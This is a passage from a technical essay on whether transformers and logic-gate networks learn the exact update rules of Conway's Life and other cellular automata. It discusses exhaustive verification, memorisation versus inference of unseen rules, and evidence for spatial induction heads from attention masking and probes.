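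Cells outside a given 3 by 3 block can affect the output of attention because every cell receives a positive weight. Attention computes a matching score for each cell, takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so even a poor match gets a small weight. On a 16 by 16 board, 247 cells lie outside the block, and their small weights can add up.

Suppose these distant cells share 20 per cent of the total weight equally, leaving each cell in the block with 0.8/9, or about 0.089. On a half-live board, the distant cells add about 0.1 to the average. This amount hardly varies between random boards, so the classifier can learn to subtract it. On a nearly empty board, the distant cells add almost nothing, but the classifier still subtracts 0.1. That is slightly more than one neighbour's weight, so it counts three live cells as about two. Such a model would be almost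 perfect on half-live boards but would get a lone blinker wrong.

More generally, if the distant cells share a total weight L equally, one neighbour changes the average by (1 − L)/9, and the background can shift it by as much as L. Adjacent counts stay distinguishable on every background only if L is smaller than (1 − L)/9, so L must be below one tenth. This requires the score of each distant cell to be more than ln 247, or about 5.5, below that of each cell in the block.

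The 100-step games tested this better than fresh random boards would have. Life boards usually thin out as a game goes on, so the model in the illustration would probably have failed within a few games. But the games would seldom have included a board with most of its cells live, because a half-live random board has, on average, only about 27 per cent of its cells live one step later. A model could therefore still make mistakes on very crowded boards without anyone noticing.

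The author acknowledged this problem in a reply to gwern, but said it applied to only one of two models. For the first model, the author fixed the attention matrix by hand to exact neighbour averaging and trained the rest. That model got all 3 by 3 patterns right, and the check was complete because no information from outside the block could reach the classifier. (If tokens also pass their position codes to the classifier, each pattern has to be tried at all 256 positions, which is still only 131,072 cases.) The second model learned its own attention. The author conceded that both the position of a block and the state of distant cells can alter this model's attention weights, so only a check of every possible board would be exhaustive.

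The perfect result for the hand-set matrix therefore does not carry over to the learned one. A more direct test would replace the learned matrix in the trained model with exact averaging and leave all other weights unchanged. If the predictions stayed the same across many kinds of board, including crowded and nearly empty ones, the differences between the two matrices would not matter much.

### Checking every board

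A smaller model is easy to check exhaustively. A 4 by 4 board with joined edges has 16 cells and 2^16 = 65,536 states. Each cell still has eight different neighbours, and seven cells lie outside the 3 by 3 block around it. Running a model on all 65,536 boards tests each of the block's 512 patterns at each of the 16 positions against all 2^7 = 128 backgrounds. A model that passes computes Life's update correctly on every board of that size, whatever it does internally.

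If a model fails, the same outputs help locate the fault. For each pattern and position there are 128 predictions. If they are all wrong in the same way, distant cells are not the cause, and the fault probably lies in the classifier or in how attention weights the block. If only some are wrong, distant cells influence the result. If the predictions for a pattern are right at one position and wrong at another, the model has not applied the same rule everywhere.

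The time needed to check every state rises very quickly with board size. The author's million boards took 16 minutes, or roughly 1,000 boards per second. At that speed, the 4 by 4 check would take about a minute, a 5 by 5 board, with 33.6 million states, about nine hours, and a 6 by 6 board about two years. Checking every state of a 16 by 16 board is impossible.

The model would also have to be trained at 4 by 4, because a larger model's position codes do not fit the smaller board. Passing is easier at that size because, with seven distant cells instead of 247, the scores need a gap of only ln 7, about 1.9, to keep those cells' combined weight below one tenth. Passing the check would show that a transformer of this kind can learn the complete update on a small board, but not that the 16 by 16 model has learned it.

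For a large board, researchers would have to reason from the weights. This is feasible for a transformer with a single attention operation and a classifier that acts on each token separately. Take one cell, and a classifier unit that switches on when a weighted sum of the attention output exceeds a threshold t. Let eⱼ be the exponential of cell j's matching score and vⱼ its contribution to that weighted sum. The unit switches on when

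Σ eⱼvⱼ / Σ eⱼ > t, or equivalently Σ eⱼ(vⱼ − t) > 0.

Once the state of the receiving cell is fixed, each term on the right depends on the state of only one other cell. The background most likely to keep the unit off therefore makes each distant cell's term as small as possible. Finding it takes 247 choices of the smaller of two values, one per distant cell, instead of a search through all 2^247 backgrounds. Repeating the calculation with other thresholds gives the full range of the unit's input for each pattern and position. If every combination of values within those ranges leads to the correct output, the model is correct on all boards. Models with several attention layers, or with a normalisation step before the classifier, need looser bounds and more work.

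### A network made of logic gates

One commenter in the Hacker News thread recommended a different approach, which he thought extracted the logic of Life directly. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, by Pietro Miotti and three colleagues at Google, replaces the weighted sums of an ordinary network with logic gates. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one. Two bits have four combinations, and each can lead to 0 or 1, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible gates, including AND (1 if both inputs are 1), OR (1 if at least one is) and XOR (1 if exactly one is).

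Gradient descent needs quantities that it can change gradually, and a gate that jumps between 0 and 1 does not provide them. During training, the inputs a and b may therefore be any numbers from 0 to 1, and a formula stands in for each gate:

| Gate | Formula during training |
|---|---|
| AND | ab |
| OR | a + b − ab |
| XOR | a + b − 2ab |
| pass on the first input | a |
| NOT the first input | 1 − a |

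When both inputs are 0 or 1, each formula gives the same output as its gate. For inputs a and b between 0 and 1, it gives the probability that the gate outputs 1 if its inputs are independent and are 1 with probabilities a and b.

Each place in the network starts with a mixture of all 16 gates. Training adjusts their shares but does not change the wiring. After training, each place keeps only its most probable gate, which leaves an ordinary digital circuit.

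This last step can change the output. Consider a place with 70 per cent AND, 20 per cent OR and 10 per cent XOR. For inputs 1 and 0, the mixture gives 0.3, while the AND gate that replaces it gives 0. The mixture's output does not determine which gate replaces it. Equal parts of AND and OR give (a + b)/2, and so do equal parts of "pass on the first input" and "pass on the second". Two places that behave identically in training can therefore turn into different gates, so the final circuit needs checking rather than the mixture.

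For Life, each cell's state is a single bit. The first part of the network consists of 16 small circuits. In each circuit, a layer of eight gates combines the centre cell with its neighbours, and layers of four, two and one gates then reduce the outputs to one bit. The second part, which has 23 layers, computes the cell's next state from these 16 bits and the cell's current state. Its first 16 layers have 128 gates each, and the rest narrow down to one.

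Miotti and colleagues trained the network on all 512 neighbourhood patterns, using the squared difference between predicted and correct states as the error. They held out no patterns for testing, but if the final circuit is right on all 512, it is right on a board of any size. This is because every cell runs the same circuit, which takes input only from the 3 by 3 block around that cell, and the final gates handle only exact zeros and ones. Gwern's proposed check would have proved much less about the transformer, because its design allows distant cells to influence a prediction.

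### Readable gates in an unreadable circuit

Another commenter, Legend2440, disputed that the gates had extracted the rules of Life. He wrote that the circuit contained far more gates than necessary, in the same kind of tangled structure as an ordinary neural network. He added that the training method was still statistical, whether or not the units were logic gates.

He was right about the size of the learned circuit. It has 336 active gates, but the following construction implements Life with 26.

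- A *full adder* uses five gates to add three bits, and a *half adder* uses two gates to add two. Both give a ones digit and a twos digit. Two full adders and one half adder take in the eight neighbours and output three ones digits and three twos digits (12 gates).
- Another full adder combines the three ones digits into a final ones digit b and a fourth twos digit (5 gates). The number of live neighbours is now 2t + b, where t is how many of the four twos digits are 1.
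- The cell is live at the next step exactly when t is 1 and either b or the cell's current state is 1. Testing whether exactly one of the four twos digits is 1 takes 7 gates, and the remaining conditions take 2.

The comparison is a little unfair to the learned circuit, because training could choose its gates but not its wiring. The figure of 336 leaves out gates that only pass on an input, but it may include some that have no effect on the result. Miotti and colleagues also trained a circuit to produce a checkerboard. It had 22 active gates, and after they removed those not connected to the output, five were enough. They report no such removal for Life. Their total of 3,199 possible gates is also hard to reconcile with the layers they list, which add up to 2,415.

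The wiring also makes it unlikely that the network counts neighbours in a straightforward way. In each of the 16 gathering circuits, a second-layer gate combines the results from two neighbours into one bit. To detect whether at least two of the eight neighbours are live, the circuit would have to pass on whether zero, one or two of that pair are live, and one bit cannot distinguish three cases. For the same reason, no single gathering circuit can detect "exactly three". One circuit can compute whether the count is odd or even, because that requires only one bit from each pair. The deeper part of the network has to compute everything else from the outputs of the 16 circuits, and there is no reason to expect it to do so the way a person would.

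Legend2440's point about statistics is weaker. Training was statistical in the sense that gradient descent reduced an average error, but this does not show what the finished circuit computes. Two circuits with the same 512 outputs compute the same rule, whether an engineer or a training algorithm produced them. The circuit has a world model of Life in the mechanistic sense, and anyone can follow its steps gate by gate, but those steps may not group into parts with a recognisable purpose.

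Even a very small circuit can behave in ways that are not obvious from its gates. The checkerboard spread from the bottom left of the grid to the top right, although Miotti and colleagues had not built in a preferred direction.

Standard logic design tools could simplify the learned Life circuit. But if they start from the table of 512 outputs, they produce a new circuit, which doesn't show how the learned one works even if it is readable. Removing unused gates and merging duplicates is safer because the remaining gates are still part of the original circuit.

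Because the gates are exact, researchers can also look for familiar quantities without training a probe. Each gate's output is a fixed function of the nine cells, so running all 512 patterns through the circuit gives each gate a list of 512 bits. Researchers can compare these lists with the ones for "exactly three live neighbours", "at least four" or the digits of the neighbour count. A match would identify a gate that computes the quantity exactly, and changing that gate's output would show whether the prediction depends on it. If no gate matched, the count could still be spread over several gates, and researchers would have to compare combinations of lists to find it.

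## One network trained on many rules

A network trained on several rules has to give different answers for the same board, depending on the rule in force. It could either store each rule separately and recognise which one applies, or treat the rule as a variable, a table of 18 entries that it fills in each time and applies by one general procedure. The same question arises for networks trained on several variants of Othello, where the board is hidden as well as the rule.

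### Two rules that differ in one entry

Life and HighLife differ in only one of the 18 combinations of cell state and live-neighbour count. A dead cell with six live neighbours comes alive only in HighLife. On a random board with half its cells live, all 512 neighbourhood patterns are equally likely, and 28 of them have a dead centre and six live neighbours. The two rules therefore give different results for about 5.5 per cent of cells (28/512).

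Suppose a network trains on equal numbers of Life and HighLife boards, but learns only Life and applies it to everything. It gets every cell right on the Life boards and 94.5 per cent right on the HighLife boards, so its average cell accuracy is 97.3 per cent even though it has not learned HighLife at all. On a 16 by 16 board, it gets about 14 cells wrong at every HighLife step and would almost never predict the whole board correctly. If the density of each board is a random number between 0 and 1, only 1 in 30 cells is a dead cell with six live neighbours, the one case where the rules differ, and the average rises to 98.3 per cent.

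The input must also contain enough information to identify the rule. HighLife differs from Life only in that a dead cell with six live neighbours also becomes live. A half-full 16 by 16 board contains many such cells, so the board and its successor are almost certainly enough to distinguish the two rules. A lone blinker evolves identically under both, because no dead cell near it has more than three live neighbours.

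### Holding out rules as well as boards

Testing whether a network has stored the training rules or treats the rule as a variable requires rules held out of training. New boards that follow the training rules cannot separate the two strategies, because a network that has stored Life and HighLife needs only one bit from its input to choose between them. Under a third rule, such as B37/S23, that network would still apply Life or HighLife, whereas a network that treats the rule as a variable would apply the new rule.

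If a network has stored 100 random Life-like rules and is tested on another random one, the closest stored rule typically differs from the new one in four of the 18 entries. Applying the closest rule would get roughly a fifth of the cells wrong and hardly any complete boards right. A much better score is evidence that the network isn't simply storing rules.

Recent work keeps training and test rules separate by design. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) uses separate pools of rules for training, validation and testing. *CellARC* (Lžičař) also controls how much of the information needed to answer a question appears in the examples.

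### LifeGPT: one rule, many boards

Berkovich and Buehler trained LifeGPT, a 12-layer transformer, on Life alone, using 10,000 boards. The model receives a 32 by 32 board with opposite edges joined, written out cell by cell, and generates the next board one cell at a time. They tested it on ten boards, five random and five containing well-known patterns. After about 20 passes through the training data, it got at least 99.9 per cent of cells right, which still allows one wrong cell per board.

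Accuracy depended heavily on the density of the training boards. A version trained on half-full boards fell below 80 per cent accuracy on some boards with 10 to 30 per cent of cells live. At a density of 20 per cent, a model that always predicts "dead" would be about 79 per cent accurate. A version trained on boards of every density was right on nearly all of them.

Berkovich and Buehler suggest that the first version was trained on too few births, since these are the rarest of Life's transitions on half-full boards. But each such board contains about 112 births, so rarity is not a convincing explanation. The model may instead have learned to correct for a typical half-full background, like the hypothetical averaging transformer in the previous section, and then made the wrong correction on emptier boards. Another difference is that only the second version was trained with some earlier tokens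 randomly masked. Berkovich and Buehler examined only the models' outputs, which are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Berkovich and Buehler also fed LifeGPT its own predictions for 250 steps. Three of the ten games went wrong, two after an error in a single cell and one after an error in two cells. These boards were mostly empty, with small clusters near the edges. They conclude that LifeGPT approximates Life very well but does not reproduce it exactly. Guo and Liu object to scoring such models by cell accuracy and use rollout accuracy instead.

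### Earlier tests on unseen rules

Three years before LifeGPT, Aach, Goebbert and Jitsev tested a network on rules it had not seen in training in *Generalization over different cellular automata rules*. They trained a convolutional network on 300 random rules similar to Life's, some with neighbourhoods larger than 3 by 3. The network received a few successive boards and had to predict the next one without being given the rule.

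| Neighbourhoods in training | Test | Cell accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | new boards, same rules | 98.5% |
| 3 by 3, 5 by 5, 7 by 7 | new boards, same rules | 92.2% |
| 3 by 3, 5 by 5, 7 by 7 | 30 new rules, same sizes | 77.7% |
| 3 by 3, 5 by 5, 9 by 9 | new rules, 7 by 7 | 77.5% |
| 3 by 3, 5 by 5, 7 by 7 | new rules, 9 by 9 | 70.5% |

The baseline was about 51 per cent. With the same neighbourhood sizes, the network's score fell by more than 14 percentage points on new rules, so much of its skill was specific to the rules it had trained on. The test with 30 new rules used a mix of neighbourhood sizes, and the study gives no separate figure for unseen 3 by 3 rules.

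Some of the remaining accuracy may come from shortcuts. The network did best on rules under which few cells change or nearly all cells flip, where it can mostly copy or invert the last board. Even at the 98.5 per cent accuracy in the first row, the network could be getting rare situations wrong. Aach, Goebbert and Jitsev did not look inside the network, though they proposed extracting rules from its middle layer as future work.

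Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, used far more rules. They act on a row of 20 cells, and each cell's next state depends on five cells (itself and two on either side). Five cells have 32 arrangements, so there are 2^32 such rules, about 4.3 billion, rather than the 256 elementary rules the title suggests. Burtsev trained a four-layer transformer on 950,000 sequences, each with a randomly generated rule, and tested it on 100,000 sequences whose rules did not occur in training.

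Given ten successive rows, the transformer predicted the next one with a cell accuracy of 0.96. If it had stored every training rule and applied the closest one, it would typically have got about three of the 32 entries wrong, and its accuracy would have been around 0.91. This is good evidence that the network infers something about new rules, but not that it infers them completely. If errors were independent, it would get all 20 cells of the next row right only about 44 per cent of the time. Missing evidence probably explains few of the errors, since Burtsev estimates that six or seven rows are enough to show all 32 patterns.

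He then asked for rows further ahead, and compared four ways of training:

| Training task | One step skipped | Two or three steps skipped |
|---|---|---|
| predict the later row only | 0.80 | below 0.75 |
| predict the steps in between as well | 0.95 | about 0.75 |
| predict the rule as well | 0.91 | about 0.85 |
| receive the rule as input | near perfect | about 0.75 |

Burtsev concludes that having to output the rule helps the network represent it internally. He did not probe the activations, and his last row makes this interpretation doubtful. A network given the correct rule should do at least as well as one that has to work it out, but it did worse over the longer distances. Having to output the rule may have helped training in some other way.

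Having too few layers may also limit the predictions, because a network can have the right rule but lack the depth to apply it several times. The networks that predicted the intermediate steps needed two layers for one step, at least four for two steps, seven for three and ten for four.

### AutomataGPT with the rule supplied

*AutomataGPT* (Berkovich, David and Buehler, 2025) applied LifeGPT's approach to Life-like rules in general, and its journal version (2026) added further tests. The name refers to six separate transformers, each with six layers. Three receive a rule table and a 16 by 16 board and predict the next board. The other three receive two successive boards and output the rule table. Within each group, one network was trained on 2 rules, one on 10 and one on 100.

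The main test set had two boards for each of 100 rules not used in training. Given the rule, the network trained on 100 rules predicted 197 of the 200 next boards perfectly, or 98.5 per cent. Its training data had 10,000 boards per rule, a million in all, but covered less than 0.04 per cent of the possible rules. With only 200 test boards, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4 per cent.

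This result, based on outputs alone, is strong evidence that the network uses the supplied table as a variable. Applying the closest training rule instead would have produced errors on nearly every board, except some that were almost empty or almost full. The boards also tested rare table entries better than half-full boards would have, because their density varied from 0 to 1. On average, dead cells with eight live neighbours make up 1.1 per cent of the cells on such boards, compared with 0.2 per cent on half-full ones.

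The networks trained on 2 or 10 rules did much worse. With two rules, this is because two random tables differ in about nine entries, which always change together during training. The data therefore don't show which entry controls which situation, and the network can identify the rule from any one of them. With ten rules, the entries usually don't all change together, but the rules are few enough to memorise. The researchers tested nothing between 10 and 100. In the preprint, they took the small gain from 2 to 10 as a sign of gradual improvement, but in the journal version they leave open whether the ability appears suddenly.

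### AutomataGPT with the rule missing

The networks that infer rules output two tokens for each of the 18 entries in the rule table, one for each possible next state, and exactly one of the two has to be 1. Berkovich and colleagues score the result in two ways. The first applies the inferred table to the first board and measures the share of cells that match the true next board. The network trained on 100 rules scored 96 per cent, or about ten wrong cells per board.

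The abstract misleadingly calls the other score, 82 per cent, an exact match with the rule. A table scores 100 per cent if it reproduces the one next board, even if some of its entries are wrong. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of its entries that are correct. In a separate test on 50 rules, only 20 of the inferred tables reproduced the next board. If the share was similar in the main test, the remaining tables had about 70 per cent of their entries right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

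The simple method that Elser describes, reading the rule directly off the two boards, would score 100 per cent on both measures, because any entry it has to guess plays no part in producing the next board. The boards therefore contained enough evidence for the network to succeed every time, but in 30 of 50 cases it produced a table that contradicted them. Its results on unseen rules are well above chance, but they do not show that it has learned to infer rules reliably.

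Situations missing from the first board do matter for recovering the true table. If the board contains N of the 18 situations, the other 18 − N entries can take either value, which leaves 2^(18−N) possible rules. A blinker on an empty board shows only six situations: dead cells with zero to three live neighbours, and live cells with one or two. One step of a blinker therefore fits 2^12 = 4,096 Life-like rules.

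Berkovich and colleagues also give a formula for the expected number of situations that appear on a random board with W² cells. If a situation has probability q at any one cell, it appears somewhere on the board with probability about 1 − (1 − q)^(W²), and the expected number is the sum of these probabilities over all 18 situations. For a half-full 16 by 16 board, the sum is about 15.5, so even a perfect program has to guess two or three entries.

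These guesses affect later steps. Berkovich and colleagues ran each of the 20 tables that had reproduced the next board for 100 steps alongside the true rule. Two tables matched the rule for all 100 steps, but most went wrong at the very next step. By the tenth board, typically only about half the cells agreed, as expected for two unrelated half-full boards. The tables probably diverged because later boards contained situations missing from the first. The researchers propose training on longer sequences, which would usually cover more table entries.

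They also checked whether the network did better on rules close to its training rules. Among the imperfect tables, accuracy had little or no correlation with the distance to the closest training rule. This is consistent with the network not simply copying stored rules, but the test is weak because the distances hardly vary. With 100 random training rules, the closest one to a new rule differs from it in three to five entries about nine times out of ten.

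Another test flipped some cells' next states depending on the states of distant cells, and accuracy dropped sharply. The drop is little evidence about the network, because no table of 18 entries can describe a world where distant cells matter.

All of these results come from the networks' outputs, and Berkovich and colleagues leave study of the internals to future work. A more direct test that still uses only outputs would be to give the network that receives the rule the same board twice, once with Life's table and once with HighLife's, which differ in a single entry. If the network treats each entry as a variable, its two predictions should differ at every dead cell with six live neighbours and nowhere else. Repeating this for each of the 18 entries would show whether changing one entry also affects predictions that depend on others. Finding where the network looks up an entry would still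 require interventions on its activations.

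## How a two-layer transformer infers an unseen rule from its history

A network can apply a rule it has never seen by searching the earlier frames for a cell that had the same neighbourhood pattern and predicting whatever that cell became. It doesn't need to store the rule's table. Language models do something similar with words. In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu, Thickstun and Dean work out how a two-layer transformer could do this on a grid and look for signs of it in networks they trained.

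### Copying what came next

In the sequence A B C A, a model with no information about these letters can still predict that B comes next, because B followed A the first time. An *attention head* is a single attention operation, and a layer can run several in parallel. An *induction head* makes this prediction with the help of a head in the layer below. The lower head copies the identity of the previous token into each token's activations, so the activations at B record that A preceded it. The induction head compares the last A with these records, finds the match at B and copies B into the prediction. This takes two layers because B alone doesn't include any information about the token before it.

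Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in 2021. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argue that these heads play a large part in *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a regularity from its input without changing its weights. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) recounts the early evidence from small transformers made only of attention layers. Induction heads emerged at the point in training when the models began to use context better, measured by how much better they predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing the heads reduced this difference.

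Copying of this kind can look like knowledge of a world. When a language model reads a random walk on a graph, written as a list of node names, its activations come to mirror the layout of the graph. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes a simpler explanation for the model's valid predictions, which is that it repeats whatever followed the current name earlier in the walk. Consecutive names are always neighbours, so this copying always produces a valid step, whether or not the model has a map of the graph. Removing the attention heads that do the copying hurt performance far more than removing random heads. Copying would not have been enough in Matsutani and colleagues' fruit-grid task, where the model had to name a node two steps away in a given direction.

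In a two-state automaton, the token that followed the last live cell is no guide to the next one. The model has to look up the pattern in the previous frame. Here are three frames of elementary Rule 110 on a row of eight cells with joined ends:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frame 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| frame 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
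| frame 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a model is given the first two frames and must predict the third from left to right. Cell a depends on h, a and b in frame 2, which are 0, 1, 1. The same pattern occurred in frame 1 at a, b and c, and cell b then became 1, so the prediction is 1. Cell b depends on 1, 1, 1, which frame 1 does not contain, so the model can only guess. Once the true answer, 0, is in the sequence, it serves as the precedent for cells c and d.

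A pattern is covered once an earlier cell has developed from it, so the cells of the first frame cover no patterns. The model can encounter each pattern uncovered only once, because the outcome immediately becomes a precedent.

### A grid read as one line of tokens

Kazemian and colleagues write each frame row by row, with a separator token after each row except the last, which ends with a different separator. A 6 by 6 grid therefore takes 42 tokens. A cell's own previous state lies 42 tokens back, its left and right neighbours 43 and 41, the cell above 49 and the cell below 35. Because opposite edges of the grid join, the cell above one in the top row is in the bottom row, and its previous state lies only 7 tokens back.

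The network receives no coordinates. As in the Hacker News transformer, each place in the sequence has its own learned position code. A single fixed score for each distance in the sequence would not work. On a row of 16 cells (17 tokens per frame), it would have to rank a distance of 2 above 31 for the first cell and below 31 for the fifteenth. The token for the first cell needs the last cell of the previous frame, which is two tokens back, while the token 31 back belongs to an older frame. The token for the fifteenth cell needs the first cell of the previous frame, which is 31 tokens back, while the token two back belongs to the frame in progress.

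An offset measured on the grid would work if it accounted for the joined edges, but then the designer would be supplying the geometry. The proof also does not cover models with several layers or the rotary position encodings common in language models.

Each token predicts the next token, so it needs the neighbourhood of the cell to its right. It also needs its own neighbourhood, so that it can serve as a precedent later. On a row, these are the cells at offsets 0, 1, 2 and −1, 0, 1 in the previous frame, four different cells in all. The total is eight for the five-cell *von Neumann neighbourhood* (a cell and the four that share a side with it) and twelve for Life's 3 by 3 block.

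### The best prediction is a count

Kazemian and colleagues also study random rules, under which a pattern fixes only the probabilities of the next state. Their program draws these probabilities afresh for every sequence and hides them from the network. No predictor can then have a lower expected error (measured by log loss) than

P(y | c) = (n_cy + a) / (n_c + Va)

Here c is the pattern that determines the next cell, and y is a state that cell might take. Of the earlier cells, n_c developed from c, and n_cy of those turned into y. V is the number of states. The constant a sets how the program draws the probabilities. In the experiments a = 1, which makes every set of probabilities equally likely at the start.

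Suppose there are two states, and the pattern "live, live, dead" has occurred seven times, followed by a live cell five times. The formula gives (5 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 0.67 for live and (2 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 0.33 for dead. Its estimate for live is slightly closer to even odds than the raw frequency, 5/7, or 0.71. The formula gives live a probability of 1/2 if the pattern has not yet occurred, and 2/3 if it has occurred once and was followed by a live cell.

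A deterministic rule corresponds to the limit where a approaches 0. A single earlier occurrence of c is then enough to determine the prediction, because n_cy/n_c is 1 for the state that followed and 0 for the others. The formula therefore acts as a rule table that is filled in as the sequence goes on.

### One head per cell, or one head for all

The proposed circuit, a *spatial induction head*, gathers the neighbourhood in layer 1 and searches for matches in layer 2. Kazemian and colleagues give two sets of weights for the layer 1 step.

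With *dedicated heads*, layer 1 has one head for each cell it needs, four on a row and eight on the grid. Each head attends to the cell at one fixed offset in the previous frame and writes that cell's state into a separate slot in the activations. Attention always leaves a little weight on other cells, so the slots hold approximate states, but the error can be made arbitrarily small.

A *shared head* attends to all the cells at once. This would normally blend their states into one average, so the construction adds an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, a small network that acts on each token separately) to pull them apart again. On a row of two-state cells, it works like this:

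- A live cell gets twice the attention weight of a dead one. In place of its state, each cell passes on a label, its position modulo 4. The four cells to gather are adjacent, so they always carry four different labels (if the length of the row is a multiple of four).
- An extra token with a fixed weight takes part as a reference. Suppose the four cells are live, dead, live and live, and their positions all score equally. The weights are then in the proportion 2, 1, 2, 2, plus 1 for the reference. After division by the total, 8, the head outputs 0.25, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.25 in the label slots and 0.125 in the reference slot.
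- The MLP compares each label slot with 1.5 times the reference. Larger means live and smaller means dead, whatever the total was. The current token's position code determines which slot belongs to which neighbour.

This recovers the states exactly. The MLP needs at most 38 units for the row and 206 for the 6 by 6 grid, which uses twelve labels.

### Why the position code stays small

Two numbers can encode a cell's position on a row of any length. Cell z on a row of W cells is assigned the angle 360° × z/W, and its code is the cosine and sine of that angle. To find the cell δ places to the right, an attention head rotates the current token's code by δ steps and takes its dot product with the code of every other cell. For a cell at z′, the result is cos(360° × (z′ − z − δ)/W), which equals 1 at the target cell and is smaller everywhere else. The joined ends of the row need no special treatment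 because the first and last cells are neighbours on the circle.

This takes two numbers for each dimension of the grid. Picking out the previous frame in the same way takes two more, and marking the first frame takes one. Dedicated heads therefore need 5 position numbers on a row and 7 on a two-dimensional grid, regardless of grid size or the number of frames.

A shared head has to rank a whole set of cells above all others. In general this takes more numbers, but how many depends on the size of the neighbourhood and not on the size of the grid. On the 6 by 6 grid, four are enough. With δ₁ as the offset down the grid and δ₂ as the offset along the row, the score

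1.5 cos(60° × δ₁) + cos(60° × (δ₂ − ½))

is at least 1.5 for the eight cells to gather and at most 0.75 for the other 28. The half-step is there because the set reaches one cell further to the right than to the left.

A bigger grid requires larger weights. On a row of 16 cells, the closest wrong cell scores only 0.076 less than the right one, and on a row of 32 only 0.019 less, so the gap shrinks roughly with the square of the width. To keep attention on the right cell, the construction multiplies the scores by at least 95 for 16 cells and 420 for 32. The result limits how many numbers the code needs, but it does not show that training will find the code, or find it as easily on a large grid as on a small one.

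### Matching, and a trap in the first frame

Layer 2 compares the pattern for the next cell with the pattern that each earlier cell developed from. If each state has its own coordinate, the dot product of two patterns is the number of cells on which they agree, which is k for an exact match in a neighbourhood of k cells and at most k − 1 otherwise. Multiplying these scores by a large factor β gives an exact match at least e^β times the weight of any other pattern. All exact matches score the same, so attention averages the states that followed them, which gives n_cy/n_c. An additional token, with its value divided equally among the V states and Va times the weight of one match, adds a to the numerator and Va to the denominator, as in the formula.

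For a deterministic rule, β doesn't need to be very large. In a sequence of 170 tokens with only one precedent, a gap of about 6.2 between the scores is enough to guarantee the right answer. Random rules are harder because all matches must also have nearly equal weight, and a larger β magnifies small errors from layer 1.

The first frame can mislead the circuit. Suppose eight live cells in a row all die at the next step. Once the first cell of the second frame appears, the sequence contains one real example of the rule, "live, live, live becomes dead". But the cells of the first frame are live, and so is everything layer 1 can gather for them, so they look like eight examples of "live, live, live becomes live". The head would put 8/9 of its weight on the wrong answer. The position code therefore has to mark the first frame so that layer 2 can ignore it.

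### Accuracy on unseen rules

Kazemian and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 50 million sequences in each of three settings: elementary rules, three-state rules on a row of cells, and two-state rules with the von Neumann neighbourhood. Mirroring an elementary rule, or swapping its live and dead cells, gives an equivalent rule, so they grouped the 256 elementary rules into 88 families and kept each family entirely in either the training set or the test set.

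With deterministic rules, the results were:

| | Elementary | Three states | Von Neumann |
|---|---|---|---|
| grid | row of 16 | row of 32 | 6 by 6 |
| neighbourhood patterns | 8 | 27 | 32 |
| training rules | 203 | 3,621,300 | 315,859 |
| test rules | 25 | 122,640 | 10,904 |
| frames given, of total | 4 of 10 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| all cells right, shared head | 99.90% | 99.94% | 100.00% |
| all cells right, dedicated heads | 99.94% | 99.89% | 99.89% |

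Cell accuracy in rollouts was at least 99.99 per cent throughout. The last two rows of the table come from a different test, in which the network predicted each cell from the true history, but they equal the rollout accuracy. This is because a rollout's input is the true history until the first mistake, so rollouts go wrong in exactly those sequences where the network makes an error in the other test.

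The transformer could not reach these scores by applying rules memorized in training. Nearly every elementary rule differs from some training rule in just one of its eight entries, but applying that training rule instead would get about one cell in eight wrong on a random row.

These scores are well above the 0.96 per cell of Burtsev's transformer, but the two results are not directly comparable. Burtsev used far fewer training sequences, and Kazemian and colleagues discarded every test sequence whose opening frames did not show all the patterns, so their networks never had to guess. The long rollouts are also consistent with the sharp drop Burtsev found over several steps, because his networks had to predict a later frame directly, while a rollout generates every frame in between.

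For random rules, cell accuracy is a poor measure because two runs of the same rule soon differ by chance. In the elementary setting, sampled rollouts from the networks and from the counting formula both matched the recorded run in about 55 per cent of cells. Kazemian and colleagues therefore compare the networks' predicted probabilities with the formula's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0044 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). For scale, a predictor that gives a probability of 55 per cent where the formula gives 50 has a divergence of 0.005 nats.

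The networks were further from the true rule than from the formula. With the true history as input, the elementary shared-head network had a divergence of 0.0020 nats from the formula and 0.0185 from the rule, and the dedicated-heads network had 0.0046 and 0.0211. The difference is 0.0165 for both networks because it is the average distance between the formula itself and the true rule. It is also the same for both networks in the other settings, at 0.0855 for three states and 0.0286 on the grid. Most of the remaining error comes from the shortness of the history, and a better network could not remove it.

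### Masking attention

Good predictions could still come from some other mechanism, so Kazemian and colleagues measured where the trained heads attend on 20,000 test sequences. In all three settings, both kinds of network put a substantial share of their attention on the cells expected under the proposed mechanism, which are the neighbourhood in layer 1 and the matching precedents in layer 2.

They then set the attention from the predicting token to those cells to zero and rescaled the rest. Doing this in either layer 1 or layer 2 lowered cell accuracy. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen cells, drawn from the same frame in layer 1 and from non-matching earlier cells in layer 2. Averaged over three random choices, this had little effect.

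The control masks the same number of cells, but those cells may receive less attention. If a head attends mostly to the predicted cells, masking random cells removes little attention and would have little effect. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of attention. The masking results still show that the networks depend on the information these heads retrieve, which the attention weights alone would not establish.

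### Probing layer by layer

Kazemian and colleagues also trained linear probes on each token's activations at five stages, from the embedding (the token's state and position code, before any attention) to the output of layer 2. One probe had to identify the neighbourhood pattern of the next cell, and another the probabilities given by the counting formula. They used separate rules to train, tune and test the probes. For deterministic rules, they also balanced the patterns so that a probe could not score well by guessing the common ones. Because there were only 25 elementary test rules, they rotated the split five times so that each rule was used for testing once.

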